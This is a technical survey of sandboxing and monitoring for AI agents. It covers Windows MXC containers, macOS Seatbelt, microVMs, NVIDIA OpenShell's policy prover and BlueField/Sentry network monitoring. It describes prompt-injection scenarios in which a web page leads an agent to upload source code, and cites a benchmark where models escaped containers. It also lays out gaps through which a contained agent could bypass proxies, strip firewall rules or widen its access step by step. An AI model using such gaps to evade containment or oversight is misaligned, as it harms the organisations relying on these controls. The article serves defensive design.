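| MXC on Microsoft's cloud PCs for agents | Planned as of June |

Microsoft was developing WSL containers as a standalone Windows feature and aimed to finish them in autumn 2026, according to ITdaily's *Microsoft ships Linux containers to Windows*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported that the June preview ran session containers without an interactive desktop. But by October, ilsoftware.it described session containers as the choice for agents that operate graphical programs.

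The agents that supported MXC at the October release included OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Replit, according to JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026). Support for agents from Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta was due later.

### One folder and one service

Suppose Maria's company wants a coding agent to edit files only in `C:\Work\shop` and contact only one payment service. The folder rule is easy to write, but limiting the agent to one service is harder because, according to Microsoft's documentation for the June preview, filtering by destination did not yet work on Windows. Holmwood found code for firewall rules that apply only to a container's identity, so the feature was at least in development.

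The usual workaround is a proxy, a program on the same PC that receives the agent's web requests and forwards only those for the payment service. *MXC (Windows)*, part of Varlock's documentation for its own proxy, says MXC can force web traffic through one. Holmwood found that in the June version on Windows, programs that ignored the proxy setting could connect directly. According to the personal notes page, the October documentation says MXC blocks direct connections on Linux and macOS. A developer on Windows can check whether they are blocked there too by trying one from inside the container.

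Now suppose a web page misleads the agent into looking for Maria's tax returns and uploading the shop's source code to a stranger. The table shows what each arrangement leaves open, using the June code for the containers:

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it still exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs as Maria | Nothing beyond Maria's own limits | Her files, her programs and any website |
| Agent workspace | Maria's desktop, and her profile unless she grants access | Folders and apps open to all users; all six personal folders if she agrees to share them; any website |
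| Process container | Files outside the listed folders | The Windows kernel that the rest of the PC uses; other websites if a program can avoid the proxy |
| Session container | Maria's profile, clipboard and stored secrets | Whatever else Windows lets the agent's account reach; apparently any website, since MXC passed the session no network rule |
| WSL container | Windows files outside the mounted folders | The real project folder; other websites if code in the container can change the firewall rules there |
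| NanVix microVM | The Windows kernel and all files that MXC did not copy in | The project folder, which receives the agent's edits at the end |

In WSL, MXC filtered traffic by destination using firewall rules installed inside the container, which had to run with network-administration rights. If the agent's code holds the same rights, it could presumably remove the rules, and the control would then fail Anderson's tamper-proof test. With NanVix, MXC copied edited files back even when the program ended with an ordinary error, though not after a crash or a timeout, so the microVM protects the PC better than the project's files.

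In every arrangement, the agent can still ruin the code in `shop` or send all of it to the payment service, because the company allowed both the edits and the connection. Keeping the project under version control would make bad edits easier to reverse. The payment service's access key needs separate protection, since MXC does not manage credentials. Varlock's setup gives the contained program a placeholder for the key, so the real key can stay with the proxy outside.

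The table also applies only if the whole agent runs inside the container, which isn't always the case. In the preview of GitHub Copilot's local sandbox, which uses MXC, the restrictions covered the shell commands that Copilot started, according to GitHub (2026), but Copilot itself ran outside the container. If an attacker took over the harness, the container would not limit what the harness did with Maria's rights.

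### Identity, device management and logs

Session containers solve Maria's logging problem most directly. Windows gives the session either a local identity or one from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organizations, and attributes all activity in the container to that identity. The log entry for a deleted spreadsheet would then name the agent. For Entra identities, the June code passed a short-lived sign-in token to Windows and kept no copy.

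A coding agent in a process container still runs in the user's session. Microsoft says Windows can tag the agent's processes and their tokens, the records Windows uses to determine whose rights a process has. Entra should eventually separate agents from people across a company, but Exame listed this among the controls still to come.

Giving an agent its own identity risks letting it accumulate too much access. Microsoft describes the access of an agent that acts on a user's behalf as temporary, granted at the time of each request, whereas an agent with its own identity has "persistent, accumulative access". If people keep sharing files with the agent and nobody reviews what it can open, it could end up with more access than any one employee. Clear logs help investigators afterwards but don't prevent this buildup.

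Administrators can control several things that an ordinary user or an agent cannot:

- Only an administrator can turn on the agent workspace, which other users on the PC then also get.
- Organizations can set and enforce the policy for Copilot's local sandbox through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, or a competing product, according to GitHub.
- Microsoft (2026) made controls for WSL containers available through Group Policy, the older Windows system for company-wide settings, and said Intune support would follow within weeks.
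- Intune will let administrators restrict process containers regardless of what the developer's policy permits.

Until Intune can restrict process containers, the developer largely decides whether to use a container and how strict its policy is. In the Copilot preview, users turned on the sandbox with a command in each session, and those who forgot had no sandbox unless their organization enforced one. The kernel may reliably check a contained program, but the whole system fails Anderson's "always invoked" test if the harness can start the same program outside the container.

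The learning and permissive modes produce activity reports only for process containers on Windows. These reports record what a policy refused or would have refused, so they are mainly useful for adjusting the policy. A harmful act that the policy allowed would not be among the refusals. Defender, the antivirus software in Windows, scans separately for prompt injection.

### Microsoft's warnings and outside reviews

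Microsoft warned in its documentation that the preview's profiles were not yet security boundaries, and said that some policies MXC generated were "overly permissive". Microsoft uses "security boundary" to mean a separation that it commits to defend by fixing ways around it. In October 2025, it had made that commitment for the boundaries beneath the agent workspace.

Microsoft removed the MXC warning on 6 October 2026, the day before the stable release. One user reported in personal notes that none of the containers had changed along with the warning, and decided to keep treating MXC as protection against accidents but not against a determined attacker. This is one person's judgement, but removing a warning is weak evidence that a sandbox has become stronger. Other changes between June and October are better evidence. For example, process containers on Windows can now enforce a list of forbidden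 paths, which they could not do in June. Microsoft's *Create Process in Sandbox* still warns that the system call behind the newest process containers is experimental and may change.

Holmwood's review, the most detailed outside account, describes how the isolation works but not whether it withstands attack. The June code included a Microsoft program that tests whether operations such as reading the clipboard are blocked inside a container. The program is useful for finding regressions, but it isn't an independent test.

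Programmers also discussed the October release at length on the forum Hacker News. One commenter claimed to have escaped the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked. Another had almost no confidence in the code because its documentation read as if a language model had written it. Supporters replied that setting up a different sandbox correctly on each operating system is hard, and that most developers would do worse on their own. These comments don't measure how well MXC contains an agent, so a company that plans to run hostile code in it should wait for an independent attack test or commission one.

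### macOS and phones

Apple's closest equivalent to a process container is the kernel sandbox that developers call Seatbelt. OpenAI's Codex and MXC both use it on Macs. The program that starts the agent's tools supplies a profile, a list of rules that can begin by denying everything and then allow particular files and services. If two rules conflict, the later one applies, so MXC puts its forbidden paths last. MXC applies the profile just before a tool starts, so the tool never runs without it.

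Seatbelt can't filter connections by website name. With the June version of MXC on a Mac, a policy meant to allow only the payment service would have allowed every site, which is worse than an error because the developer might not notice. By October MXC rejected such policies, and its documentation suggested a proxy instead. In the Hacker News discussion, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's sandbox software, which uses the same macOS features, does support lists of permitted domains.

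Two other macOS interfaces let a separate security product supervise programs that did not sandbox themselves. Endpoint Security reports events such as program starts and file openings across the whole Mac, and for some events it waits for the product to allow or refuse them. If the product misses the deadline to respond, macOS shuts it down. Network Extension lets a filter inspect network connections and drop selected ones.

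| Interface | Who sets the rules | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | The program that starts the agent's tools | File access, system services, or all network use |
| Endpoint Security | A security product with Apple's permission | Program starts and many file operations |
| Network Extension | A filter that the user or an administrator approves | Individual network connections |

A company could run each tool under Seatbelt and use Endpoint Security and Network Extension to catch agents that run without it. Neither framework has a special category for agents, so the security product has to identify an agent's program and track its child processes, as an eBPF program on Linux does.

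Phones isolate apps more strictly from the start. Android gives each app its own Linux user account, and iOS also confines each app to its own storage, so an agent app can't simply open another app's files. To act in other apps, the agent needs a route provided by the operating system, such as Android's AppFunctions. An app declares particular functions, such as creating a note, and only callers that hold a special Android permission can use them. Through AppFunctions, an agent can request only actions that the app's developer chose to offer, but the system doesn't check whether the user wanted a particular note created.

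## Sandboxed runtimes and virtual machines

Landlock, Seatbelt and Windows process containers all fail if an attacker takes over the kernel they share with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine puts a second kernel between the program and the host, and the processor isolates the two kernels from each other.

### What the processor adds

The kernel inside a virtual machine is called the guest kernel. When an agent's Python script opens a file, the guest kernel handles the system call and the host's kernel never receives it. The processor runs the guest kernel in a restricted mode. Most instructions execute at full speed, but some, such as those that operate an emulated disk, make the processor pause the guest and hand control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor carries out the operation and resumes the guest.

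The processor also restricts memory. Programs use virtual addresses, and a kernel normally keeps tables that translate these into physical addresses. In a virtual machine, the guest kernel's tables produce only an intermediate address. The processor translates this again, using a second set of tables that the hypervisor controls:

host address = H(G(v))

Here v is the program's virtual address, G is the guest kernel's translation and H is the hypervisor's.

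An attacker who takes over the guest kernel can rewrite the guest's page tables, but the processor still translates the resulting addresses through the hypervisor's page tables. Those tables have entries only for the virtual machine's own memory, and they are stored outside it, where the guest can't change them. If the hypervisor gave the guest 2 GB, every address the guest can produce leads either to those 2 GB or to nothing, in which case the processor stops the access and alerts the hypervisor. To get further, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the processor, or something the operator chose to share with the guest.

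The second translation takes time. Processors store recent translations, but when an address isn't among them, the processor must look it up in both the guest's and the hypervisor's tables. With four levels in each, that can take 24 memory reads instead of 4, because every step through the guest's tables needs its own translation through the hypervisor's.

These tables apply to code on the CPU. A GPU or network card can also read and write memory without going through the CPU. If an operator gives a virtual machine direct control of a GPU, the guest's driver sets the addresses that the GPU uses, and a hostile guest could point it at the host's memory. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which sits between devices and memory, prevents this by checking each device's requests against a table that the hypervisor sets up for that device. It does not erase the GPU's own memory between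 customers, so software has to do that.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A container is a group of ordinary processes that share the host's kernel, which gives them a separate view of files, other processes and the network. Alex Zenla, the founder of the security company Edera, argues in LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* that the shared kernel makes containers unsuitable for agents at scale, because one kernel bug can defeat the container along with any seccomp or eBPF rules inside it. She cites SandboxEscapeBench, a test of nine language models on 18 container escape scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped about half the time. When the containers had certain common configuration mistakes, leading models always escaped.

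Edera sells isolation based on virtual machines, so Zenla has a commercial interest in the comparison. Scenarios of this kind are also designed to have a way out, so the result doesn't mean that half of all well-configured containers would fail. But both models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at finding such mistakes.

gVisor, which Google developed, is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, making a smaller set of calls to the host's kernel. A bug in a rarely used part of the host's kernel is therefore harder to reach. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some don't run at all because gVisor doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux.

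Amazon's Firecracker runs microVMs with only a few emulated devices, which leaves less code for a guest to attack. Kata Containers packages a virtual machine so that Kubernetes, the most common system for running containers across many servers, can manage it like a container. Kata Containers works with several hypervisors, including Firecracker.

| Arrangement | Host code that a hostile program can reach | Start-up | Extra memory |
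|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host kernel's system calls, minus any that seccomp blocks | Fastest, since the kernel only starts a process | Very little |
| gVisor | gVisor, then a smaller set of host system calls | Slower, since gVisor starts first | One user-space kernel per sandbox |
| Firecracker | The hypervisor and a few emulated devices, after the guest kernel | About an eighth of a second, by Amazon's figure | A guest kernel, plus under 5 MB for Firecracker |
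| Kata Containers | The chosen hypervisor and its devices, after the guest kernel | Depends on the hypervisor and guest system | A guest kernel and system, plus the hypervisor |

Amazon's 2020 startup figures for Firecracker describe a minimal guest, so an agent's sandbox with compilers and a browser will take longer to become usable. The delay hardly matters for a coding agent that works for an hour, but it matters more for a service that starts a new sandbox for every tool call.

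According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's October 2026 post about its reference architecture, the cloud company CoreWeave more recently found that sandboxes started more than three times faster on NVIDIA's Vera processor than on a leading x86 processor, and that one rack could support over 11,000 agent environments at once. The test compared processors, not types of isolation, so it doesn't help anyone choose between a container and a microVM.

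GPUs complicate the choice between a sandboxed runtime and a virtual machine. gVisor's *GPU Support* says that gVisor passes a program's GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host and supports only preselected driver versions. The document calls the overhead negligible, but the host's driver remains exposed to requests from the sandbox. Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* describes an alternative in which Kubernetes assigns a physical GPU to a virtual machine. The driver then runs inside the guest, and the host relies on the IOMMU to limit what the GPU can access.

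### OpenShell's gateway, supervisor and sandbox

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs on top of these types of isolation and adds rules about what an agent may do. By November 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes, listed it as a project (CNCF, *OpenShell*, 2026).

The gateway is the central manager that creates and deletes sandboxes and stores their policies and settings. Each sandbox has a supervisor. According to an earlier edition of NVIDIA's developer guide, the supervisor gives up privileges that the agent shouldn't inherit, applies the file and system-call restrictions through Landlock and seccomp, and then launches the agent. It also opens the connection to the gateway, so the gateway doesn't need a network route into every sandbox.

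File and process rules stay fixed until someone recreates the sandbox, but network rules, credentials and the choice of model service can change while the agent runs. If an update fails, the supervisor keeps the last working configuration, so agents can continue during a fault. However, a supervisor that loses contact with the gateway would presumably also keep applying permissions that an administrator has since withdrawn.

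OpenShell's gateway can build a sandbox with the container tools Docker or Podman, with Kubernetes, or as a microVM. A standard installation uses whichever it detects unless someone picks one. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* advises using a microVM when a container boundary isn't enough. It also includes a setting that runs a single Kubernetes sandbox under Kata. An agent running in OpenShell therefore may or may not have its own kernel.

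NVIDIA's descriptions also differ on where the supervisor runs. The earlier guide places it inside every sandbox, as the parent of the agent's process, while the October post describes it as "completely separate to the sandbox". The design may have changed in between. The difference matters most in a microVM. If the supervisor shares the guest kernel with the agent, an agent that takes over that kernel also gains control of the network checks and any credentials the supervisor holds, even though the host stays safe. Taking over the guest kernel would not give the agent control of a supervisor outside the virtual machine.

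### One request, from refusal to log entry

Suppose a coding agent needs to read issue 12 in its company's `shop` project on GitHub. It runs GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, which tries to connect to `api.github.com`. OpenShell refuses outbound connections by default, so the attempt fails. The operator then adds a rule, here in the format that OpenShell uses:

```yaml
network_policies:
  read_shop_issues:
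    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/gh
    endpoints:
      - protocol: rest
        host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        rules:
          - allow:
              path: /repos/acme/shop/issues/*
              method: GET
        enforcement: enforce
```

When `gh` tries again, the request goes through five steps:

1. The sandbox sends the connection to a proxy under the supervisor's control, because programs inside have no other way out.
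2. The supervisor identifies which program made the connection, and checks that program, the destination and the port against the policy. A Python script that contacted the same address would fail here. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to scope per-tool permissions for AI agents* (2026) explains that every permitted destination comes with a list of the exact programs that may use it.
3. The proxy reads the request itself, which means decrypting it first. GET, the web's standard method for reading, is allowed for this path. A PATCH request to edit the issue would fail, even though it goes to the same server.
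4. The supervisor inserts the real GitHub access token in place of a stand-in. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* says this happens only after the network check and a separate check on the use of the credential have both succeeded.
5. The proxy forwards the request and logs the decision.

According to NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026), a log entry records the destination, the port, the program and whether the supervisor allowed or refused the connection. These details would help an investigator find an unexpected connection, but would not show what the agent sent over a permitted one.

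### A request for wider access

The agent next tries to correct a page of the project's documentation, which requires a PUT request. The supervisor blocks the request because the policy allows only GET. OpenShell lets the agent ask for a policy change rather than leaving it to look for a way around the rule.

The agent writes a proposed rule and submits it to `policy.local`, a special address inside the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal, and an approved rule takes effect without a restart. The guide's sample proposal only lets `gh` send PUT requests to the documentation folder of one repository. Agents can't use proposals to gain access to a company's internal network, because a separate protection still blocks the connection if a proposed hostname resolves to a private address.

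Developers who get dozens of such requests a day may start approving them without reading. The OpenShell contributor zredlined (2026) added automatic approval for some requests. The gateway merges the proposal into the current policy and runs the policy prover on the difference. If the prover reports nothing new, the gateway approves the change in about a second. Otherwise the proposal and the prover's evidence wait for a reviewer. The agent waits on an open connection during the review, so it uses no model tokens.

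The PUT proposal would probably wait for human review, because the prover is designed to treat a new HTTP method as a finding when the program already has a credential for that server. A proposal that only adds GET paths might not count as a finding, so access could grow in small steps that nobody reviews. An operator can guard against this by also checking each new policy against a fixed limit.

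NVIDIA tested the approval process with agents that tried to gain write access to a protected GitHub repository, in ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and got one wrong, approving a malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. But OpenShell might have rejected it only because the proposal was malformed, so this case is weak evidence that it would stop a well-formed proposal that grants too much access. The test also covered only nine hours and one target, and NVIDIA ran it on its own product.

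### What the policy prover checks

The prover compares two sets of actions. Let A(P) be every action that policy P permits, and let M be every action within the limit that the organization has set. An action here combines a program, a server, a port, an HTTP method and a path. The policy stays within the limit if

A(P) ⊆ M

which is true exactly when no action belongs to A(P) but not to M. The prover translates both sets into logical constraints and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints or establishes that there are none. If Z3 finds an action, the reviewer gets a concrete example of what would go wrong. If Z3 establishes that none exists, the policy is within the limit for every possible request, including ones that nobody thought to test.

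Suppose the limit allows `gh` to read issues in `shop`, and a proposal allows it to read anything under `/repos/acme/`. Z3 could return a GET request for a file in `/repos/acme/payroll`. Tests that only tried paths in `shop` would miss this request. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) makes the same argument for its own Z3-based verifier, warning that an agent can write a policy that passes the existing tests and then fails badly in production.

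The prover also checks for problems caused by combining rules that each seem safe. Suppose a policy allows `gh` to send only GET requests, which read data, to GitHub's API, and allows `git` to connect to GitHub so that the agent can download code. `git` uses its own protocol, so the GET rule doesn't apply to it. If the access token permits writing, `git` can upload changes even though the policy was meant to be read-only. To catch this, the prover needs information about what `git` can do and what the token permits, as well as the policy.

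The prover's answer depends on the accuracy of those descriptions. If a program's description omits a feature, or the token grants more than its record lists, the prover can approve a policy that allows a forbidden action. NVIDIA therefore claims only that the prover checks "modeled permissions". *feat(prover): OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap*, by zredlined, listed the work still to come, including support for Slack and similar services, support for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common standard for such connections), and reasoning across several sandboxes. Reasoning across sandboxes matters when agents cooperate. One agent might be allowed to read customer records and another to publish web pages. Each policy can be within its limit, but together the agents can still publish the records.

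### A proof about the policy and the program that enforces it

A correct proof of A(P) ⊆ M covers only the policy as written. The agent's actual limits depend on R(P), the set of actions that the running system permits. The proof applies to the agent only if R(P) ⊆ A(P), which the policy prover doesn't check.

R(P) can be larger for several reasons, none of which changes the policy or its proof. The proxy might interpret an unusual web address differently from the prover, so a path that appears to be in the `shop` folder leads somewhere else. The supervisor might misidentify the program that opened a connection. Or the agent might exploit the kernel and bypass the supervisor.

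The prover can also contain mistakes. Torlak (2026) addresses this problem in *SymCert* for Cedar, an authorization language used at Amazon Web Services. She warns that small errors in translating policies into logic can silently make an analysis wrong, and that testing often misses them. Her framework lets developers build such analyses and prove them correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. That would increase confidence in A(P) ⊆ M, but R(P) ⊆ A(P) would still need evidence about the proxy, the supervisor and the kernel. Proving those components correct is a far larger job because the kernel is Linux.

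### Misusing access without a credential

Keeping the GitHub token outside the sandbox prevents a misled agent from sending the token to an attacker, using it from another computer or saving it for later. The agent also can't use the token on requests that the policy forbids.

But the supervisor adds the token to every request that passes its checks, whatever the reason. Suppose the operator allows the agent to comment on issues, and the agent follows instructions on a malicious web page to post the company's source code as a comment on a public project that the policy covers. The program, server, method and path are all permitted, so the supervisor adds the token and GitHub publishes the code, without the attacker needing the token. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

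Narrower permissions reduce the damage. In this case the operator could allow comments only on private projects. Credentials that expire quickly also help, and Biometric Update reports that IBM's Vault software can issue them to agents in OpenShell. IBM's identity system can record both the agent that acted and the employee it represented, which would make the comment easier to trace. NVIDIA told Help Net Security that ServiceNow's integration can revoke an agent's access within seconds, but the source code would already be public by the time someone noticed the problem.

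### What the sandbox still shares

Running an agent in a Docker or Podman container on Linux exposes the host's kernel to the agent, because the two share it. A microVM removes most of that exposure but still depends on the hypervisor, part of which is usually in the host's kernel. On Linux, for example, OpenShell's microVMs use KVM, the kernel's virtualization feature. Any emulated disk or network card adds host code that processes input from the guest, and a shared folder lets the agent affect files outside the microVM.

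Virtual machines on one server share a physical processor. Researchers have repeatedly shown that code in one virtual machine can infer data from another by measuring its effects on shared caches and other parts of the processor. Address translation doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never reads the other machine's memory directly. Operators can avoid much of the risk by giving sensitive workloads their own processor cores or servers, though this costs more.

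The gateway sets policy for many sandboxes. According to NVIDIA's earlier guide, a gateway that runs in a container and creates Docker sandboxes needs access to Docker's control interface on the host, which normally amounts to administrator rights over the machine. Anyone who took over that gateway could weaken the rules for every agent it manages without having to break out of a sandbox.

The hypervisor has no equivalent limit on its access to guests. It maintains the second set of address tables, so whoever runs the host can use the hypervisor to map any guest's memory and read its contents, including source code, customer records and access tokens.

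## Network processors on the agent's route to models and services

Some cloud customers rent a whole server and install their own operating system on it, with no hypervisor underneath. The provider then has no software on the server that it can trust to enforce network rules. A provider that uses a hypervisor has the same problem if an attacker takes over the hypervisor. A DPU helps in both cases because it is a second computer between the server and the network.

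### How a DPU works

According to WWT, a technology integrator that works with NVIDIA, the BlueField-4 DPU has 64 Arm processor cores, 128 GB of memory, a 512 GB drive and an 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) network connection. It plugs into the server as an expansion card, and the host's operating system treats it as an ordinary network card. But the card also runs its own programs, which can intercept, monitor and change the traffic passing through it, according to Cisco's *Agent Support for NVIDIA Bluefield Networking Platform*.

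The card contains a hardware switch that connects the host to the data-centre network. A packet from the host leaves the server only if a rule in the switch's tables forwards it, and software on the DPU's own cores writes those tables.

An attacker who fully controls the host can replace its kernel, stop its security software and send any packets they like, but every packet still has to cross the switch. The attacker can't stop the program that writes the switch's rules, because it runs on the DPU's cores and in the DPU's memory. Restarting the host doesn't help, because the DPU boots separately from its own storage.

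This separation depends on how the operator configures the card. Operators often install a DPU's software from the host, and if the card continues to accept such installations, a host administrator can replace the monitor. BlueField has a "zero-trust" mode that removes the host's access to the card's settings, so an operator who wants protection from the host needs to turn it on.

Amazon moved control off the host in this way well before AI agents became a common concern. Its Nitro System, introduced in 2017, runs the networking, storage and management functions of Amazon's cloud servers on dedicated cards. This left more of the host's processor time for customers and let Amazon rent out whole machines. A customer can fully control the host's operating system but can't change Amazon's network rules. An agent that has gained administrator rights on a server is in much the same position.

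### One request through NVIDIA Sentry

NVIDIA's monitor for agents, Sentry, runs on BlueField-4. In the reference architecture, BlueField-4 sits on what NVIDIA calls the server's "only path to the model".

After a coding agent runs a test that fails, the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the test's output. This request goes through DOCA Tower, the part of Sentry that inspects network traffic. DOCA is NVIDIA's software toolkit for its DPUs. Tower is based on Envoy, an open-source proxy, and works transparently, so it doesn't depend on programs on the host obeying a proxy setting.

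According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's post, Tower ends the TLS encryption that protects web traffic and checks each request against rules in Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program for making policy decisions. The request would then go through these steps:

1. The harness opens an encrypted connection to the model service, and the host's network driver passes the packets to the DPU.
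2. The DPU's switch compares each packet's addresses and ports with its tables. A matching rule sends the packets to the Arm cores, where Tower runs. Engineers call this hardware steering.
3. Tower completes the encrypted connection in the model service's place. It presents a certificate in the service's name, signed by the company's own certificate authority. The harness accepts the certificate because the operator has set up the sandbox to trust that authority. Tower can now read the request.
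4. Tower gives OPA a description of the request, and OPA returns a decision.
5. If OPA allows the request, Tower opens a second encrypted connection to the model service and forwards it. The reply comes back through Tower, which can inspect it before the harness receives it.

The summary mentions rules based on the hash of the agent's container, which is a short fingerprint of its software. In OPA's language, Rego, such a rule might look like this, with invented names:

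```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.container_hash == data.approved.shop_coder
    input.host == "models.acme.example"
    input.method == "POST"
    input.path == "/v1/responses"
}
```

If someone alters the container, its hash no longer matches and OPA refuses the request. The hash has to come from outside the network traffic. In Sentry, a companion program called DOCA Argus collects this sort of information by reading the host's memory.

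Inspecting replies is perhaps the most useful part of the design. Although a DPU operates far below the agent, the traffic it handles between the harness and the model contains the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the next tool call. Once Tower has decrypted a reply, it could block a dangerous tool call before the harness carries it out. This would add some delay, because models usually send replies a few words at a time and Tower would have to hold back a tool call until it was complete.

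Fixed rules are inadequate for judging most conversations, so Sentry can also use specialised AI models to detect when an agent's behaviour drifts from its purpose. These models can work inline, holding each message until they have checked it, or out of band, letting the message through and raising any alarm later. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* says it is still unclear whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour. That depends on how the operator configures it and how well the monitoring models recognise problems.

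OpenShell's proxy on the host decrypts and checks requests, so a company that also runs Tower decrypts the same request twice. Tower's check on the DPU still works if an attacker has taken over the host. However, Tower handles every prompt, file excerpt and access token in readable form, which makes the DPU a valuable target.

### What the circuits decide and what software decides

Sentry's circuits handle simple, repetitive work, while programs on the Arm cores handle anything that requires reading a request. NVIDIA's statement that Sentry enforces access controls "in silicon" may therefore give the false impression that the circuits make every decision.

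| Task | Where it happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, drop or redirect a packet | Switch circuits | Addresses, ports, protocol, and whether the packet belongs to a known connection |
| Encrypt and decrypt data | Encryption circuits or Arm cores | Keys that software supplies |
| Agree on keys for a new connection | Mostly Arm cores | Certificates and private keys |
| Read a web request and apply an OPA rule | Arm cores | Server, path, identity and contents |
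| Classify a conversation with an AI model | Arm cores or a separate GPU server | The text itself |

If software on the Arm cores determines that an agent has broken a rule, the software can add an entry to the switch's tables. The switch's hardware circuits then drop that agent's packets at full speed.

The distinction matters for Anderson's third test, which requires that people be able to analyse the checking mechanism completely. A short table of permitted addresses comes close to passing, but Tower doesn't, because Envoy is a large program that runs on top of Linux.

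An agent also writes much of what Tower reads. NVIDIA says attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" BlueField's policies, and WWT says a compromise of the host "cannot reach" the DPU. Those claims are reasonable for the switch's rules but too strong for a proxy that reads hostile input. A bug in the code Tower uses to interpret requests could let an attacker reach the DPU through an ordinary request, without administrator rights on the host. An operator can reduce this risk by running the proxy without permission to change the switch's tables.

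### Rules for traffic, files and other network cards

Developers use the DOCA Flow library to program the switch and related circuits. They build a chain of "pipes" that each match certain packets and apply an action, such as dropping or encrypting them. NVIDIA describes a firewall built this way that also tracks connections, so it can accept a reply only when the host opened the connection. The firewall also works on encrypted traffic, because addresses and ports stay readable.

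For a server that runs customer-support agents, Flow could allow connections only to the model service and the customer database. A hijacked agent then couldn't attack neighbouring servers. But Flow's rules can't distinguish an agent that reads one customer's record from one that exports the whole table, because both use the same permitted connection. Telling them apart requires a program that interprets database requests.

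WWT says that Flow controls the switch through Open vSwitch, a widely used program for managing network traffic. Open vSwitch normally handles the first packet of a new connection in software, then installs a rule so that the circuits can handle the rest. Hardware speed therefore applies mainly to established connections, and an agent that constantly opens new ones puts more load on the Arm cores.

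DOCA Vault extends the DPU's control to files, which network rules alone don't cover. The files are on network storage, and the DPU presents them to the host as a local file-system device. The host's operating system uses its standard driver to send that device requests such as "open this file". Vault checks each request against the policy before fetching anything from storage. Argus identifies the program that made the request, so a policy can let the model server read a file of model weights but block an agent's shell from reading it.

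Vault can also restrict which programs run. A computer has to read a program before running it, so if all programs are on network storage, Vault can block any that aren't on an approved list. WWT considers this the most powerful control in the release for preventing agents from escaping. It wouldn't stop an agent from writing new code and running it with an approved program such as Python.

Vault's coverage has other gaps:

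- It handles files but not object storage, the type that Amazon's S3 made popular, according to the storage specialist Glenn Lockwood. He found that the storage company MinIO had announced it would use Vault to enforce security on S3 traffic, which Vault doesn't support. Lockwood helped design the integration of a competing company, VAST, and says so.
- It can't check files on a disk that the host reaches without the DPU.
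- NVIDIA says that Vault keeps enforcing policy after the host's operating system is compromised, but that can only apply to new requests. The host's kernel usually keeps copies of recently read files in memory. An attacker who controls the kernel could give such a copy to any program without another request to the DPU.

BlueField Astra lets the DPU control the server's other network cards. A Vera Rubin compute tray, which is one server in NVIDIA's rack, has four GPUs, one BlueField-4 DPU and four ConnectX-9 cards that carry data between GPUs in different servers. Host software has traditionally configured such cards, so an attacker who controlled the host could change their settings. Astra connects the DPU directly to each ConnectX-9, so the DPU sets the card's rules and the host can't.

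NVIDIA says that the DPU thereby "controls all network I/O" of the server for the first time. This control is weaker than Tower's. The DPU sets which machines a ConnectX-9 may exchange data with, and the ConnectX-9 enforces this in its own circuits. The data doesn't pass through Tower, so nothing on this route reads the contents. WWT's statement that all Ethernet traffic between racks crosses a BlueField-4 is hard to reconcile with this design.

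### Gateways in front of tools

Agents also contact tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent connects to an MCP server, asks which tools it offers and calls them. *DPU-Offloaded TLS Termination and Session Routing for Stateful MCP Traffic* (Bhamidipati and Inavolu, 2026) describes a proxy for this traffic that runs on a Marvell DPU.

Their proxy sits at the other end of the connection from Sentry, in the machine that hosts the tools. When an agent connects, the proxy decrypts the traffic and looks for a signed token that identifies the caller. It verifies the signature using stored copies of the issuer's public keys, so it doesn't have to contact the issuer each time. If the token is valid, the proxy forwards the request unencrypted to the MCP server over an isolated network. Otherwise, it returns an error and the server never receives the request.

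An MCP server may store information from earlier in a session, so the proxy records the session ID from the server's first response and sends later requests with that ID to the same server. Otherwise, an agent could start a database session on one server and have its next request sent to another server that has no record of it.

Marvell's *Agentic AI at Scale*, a blueprint written with Red Hat and F5, uses the commercial web proxy NGINX Plus for the same job. The proxy also checks that the token hasn't expired and was issued for this service.

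| Gateway | Hardware | Position | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOCA Tower | BlueField-4 | Between the agent and the model or outside services | Contents, destination and the agent's software |
| Bhamidipati and Inavolu's proxy | Marvell DPU | In front of tool servers | Whether the caller has a valid token |
| NGINX Plus blueprint | Marvell OCTEON | In front of tool servers | The token's signature, expiry, issuer and intended service |

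The Marvell designs protect tools from unauthorised callers. They do little to stop an authorised agent that a malicious document has misled, because the agent's token is still valid. A company could use both kinds of gateway, with one near the agent to check the content of its requests and another near the tools to check the caller's identity.

Placement is a weak point for the tool-side gateways. Bhamidipati and Inavolu warn that in a mixed cluster, an MCP server could start on a machine with only a standard network card, so they use Kubernetes to keep MCP servers on machines with DPUs. If someone mislabels a machine, the check fails Anderson's "always invoked" test even though the proxy works correctly.

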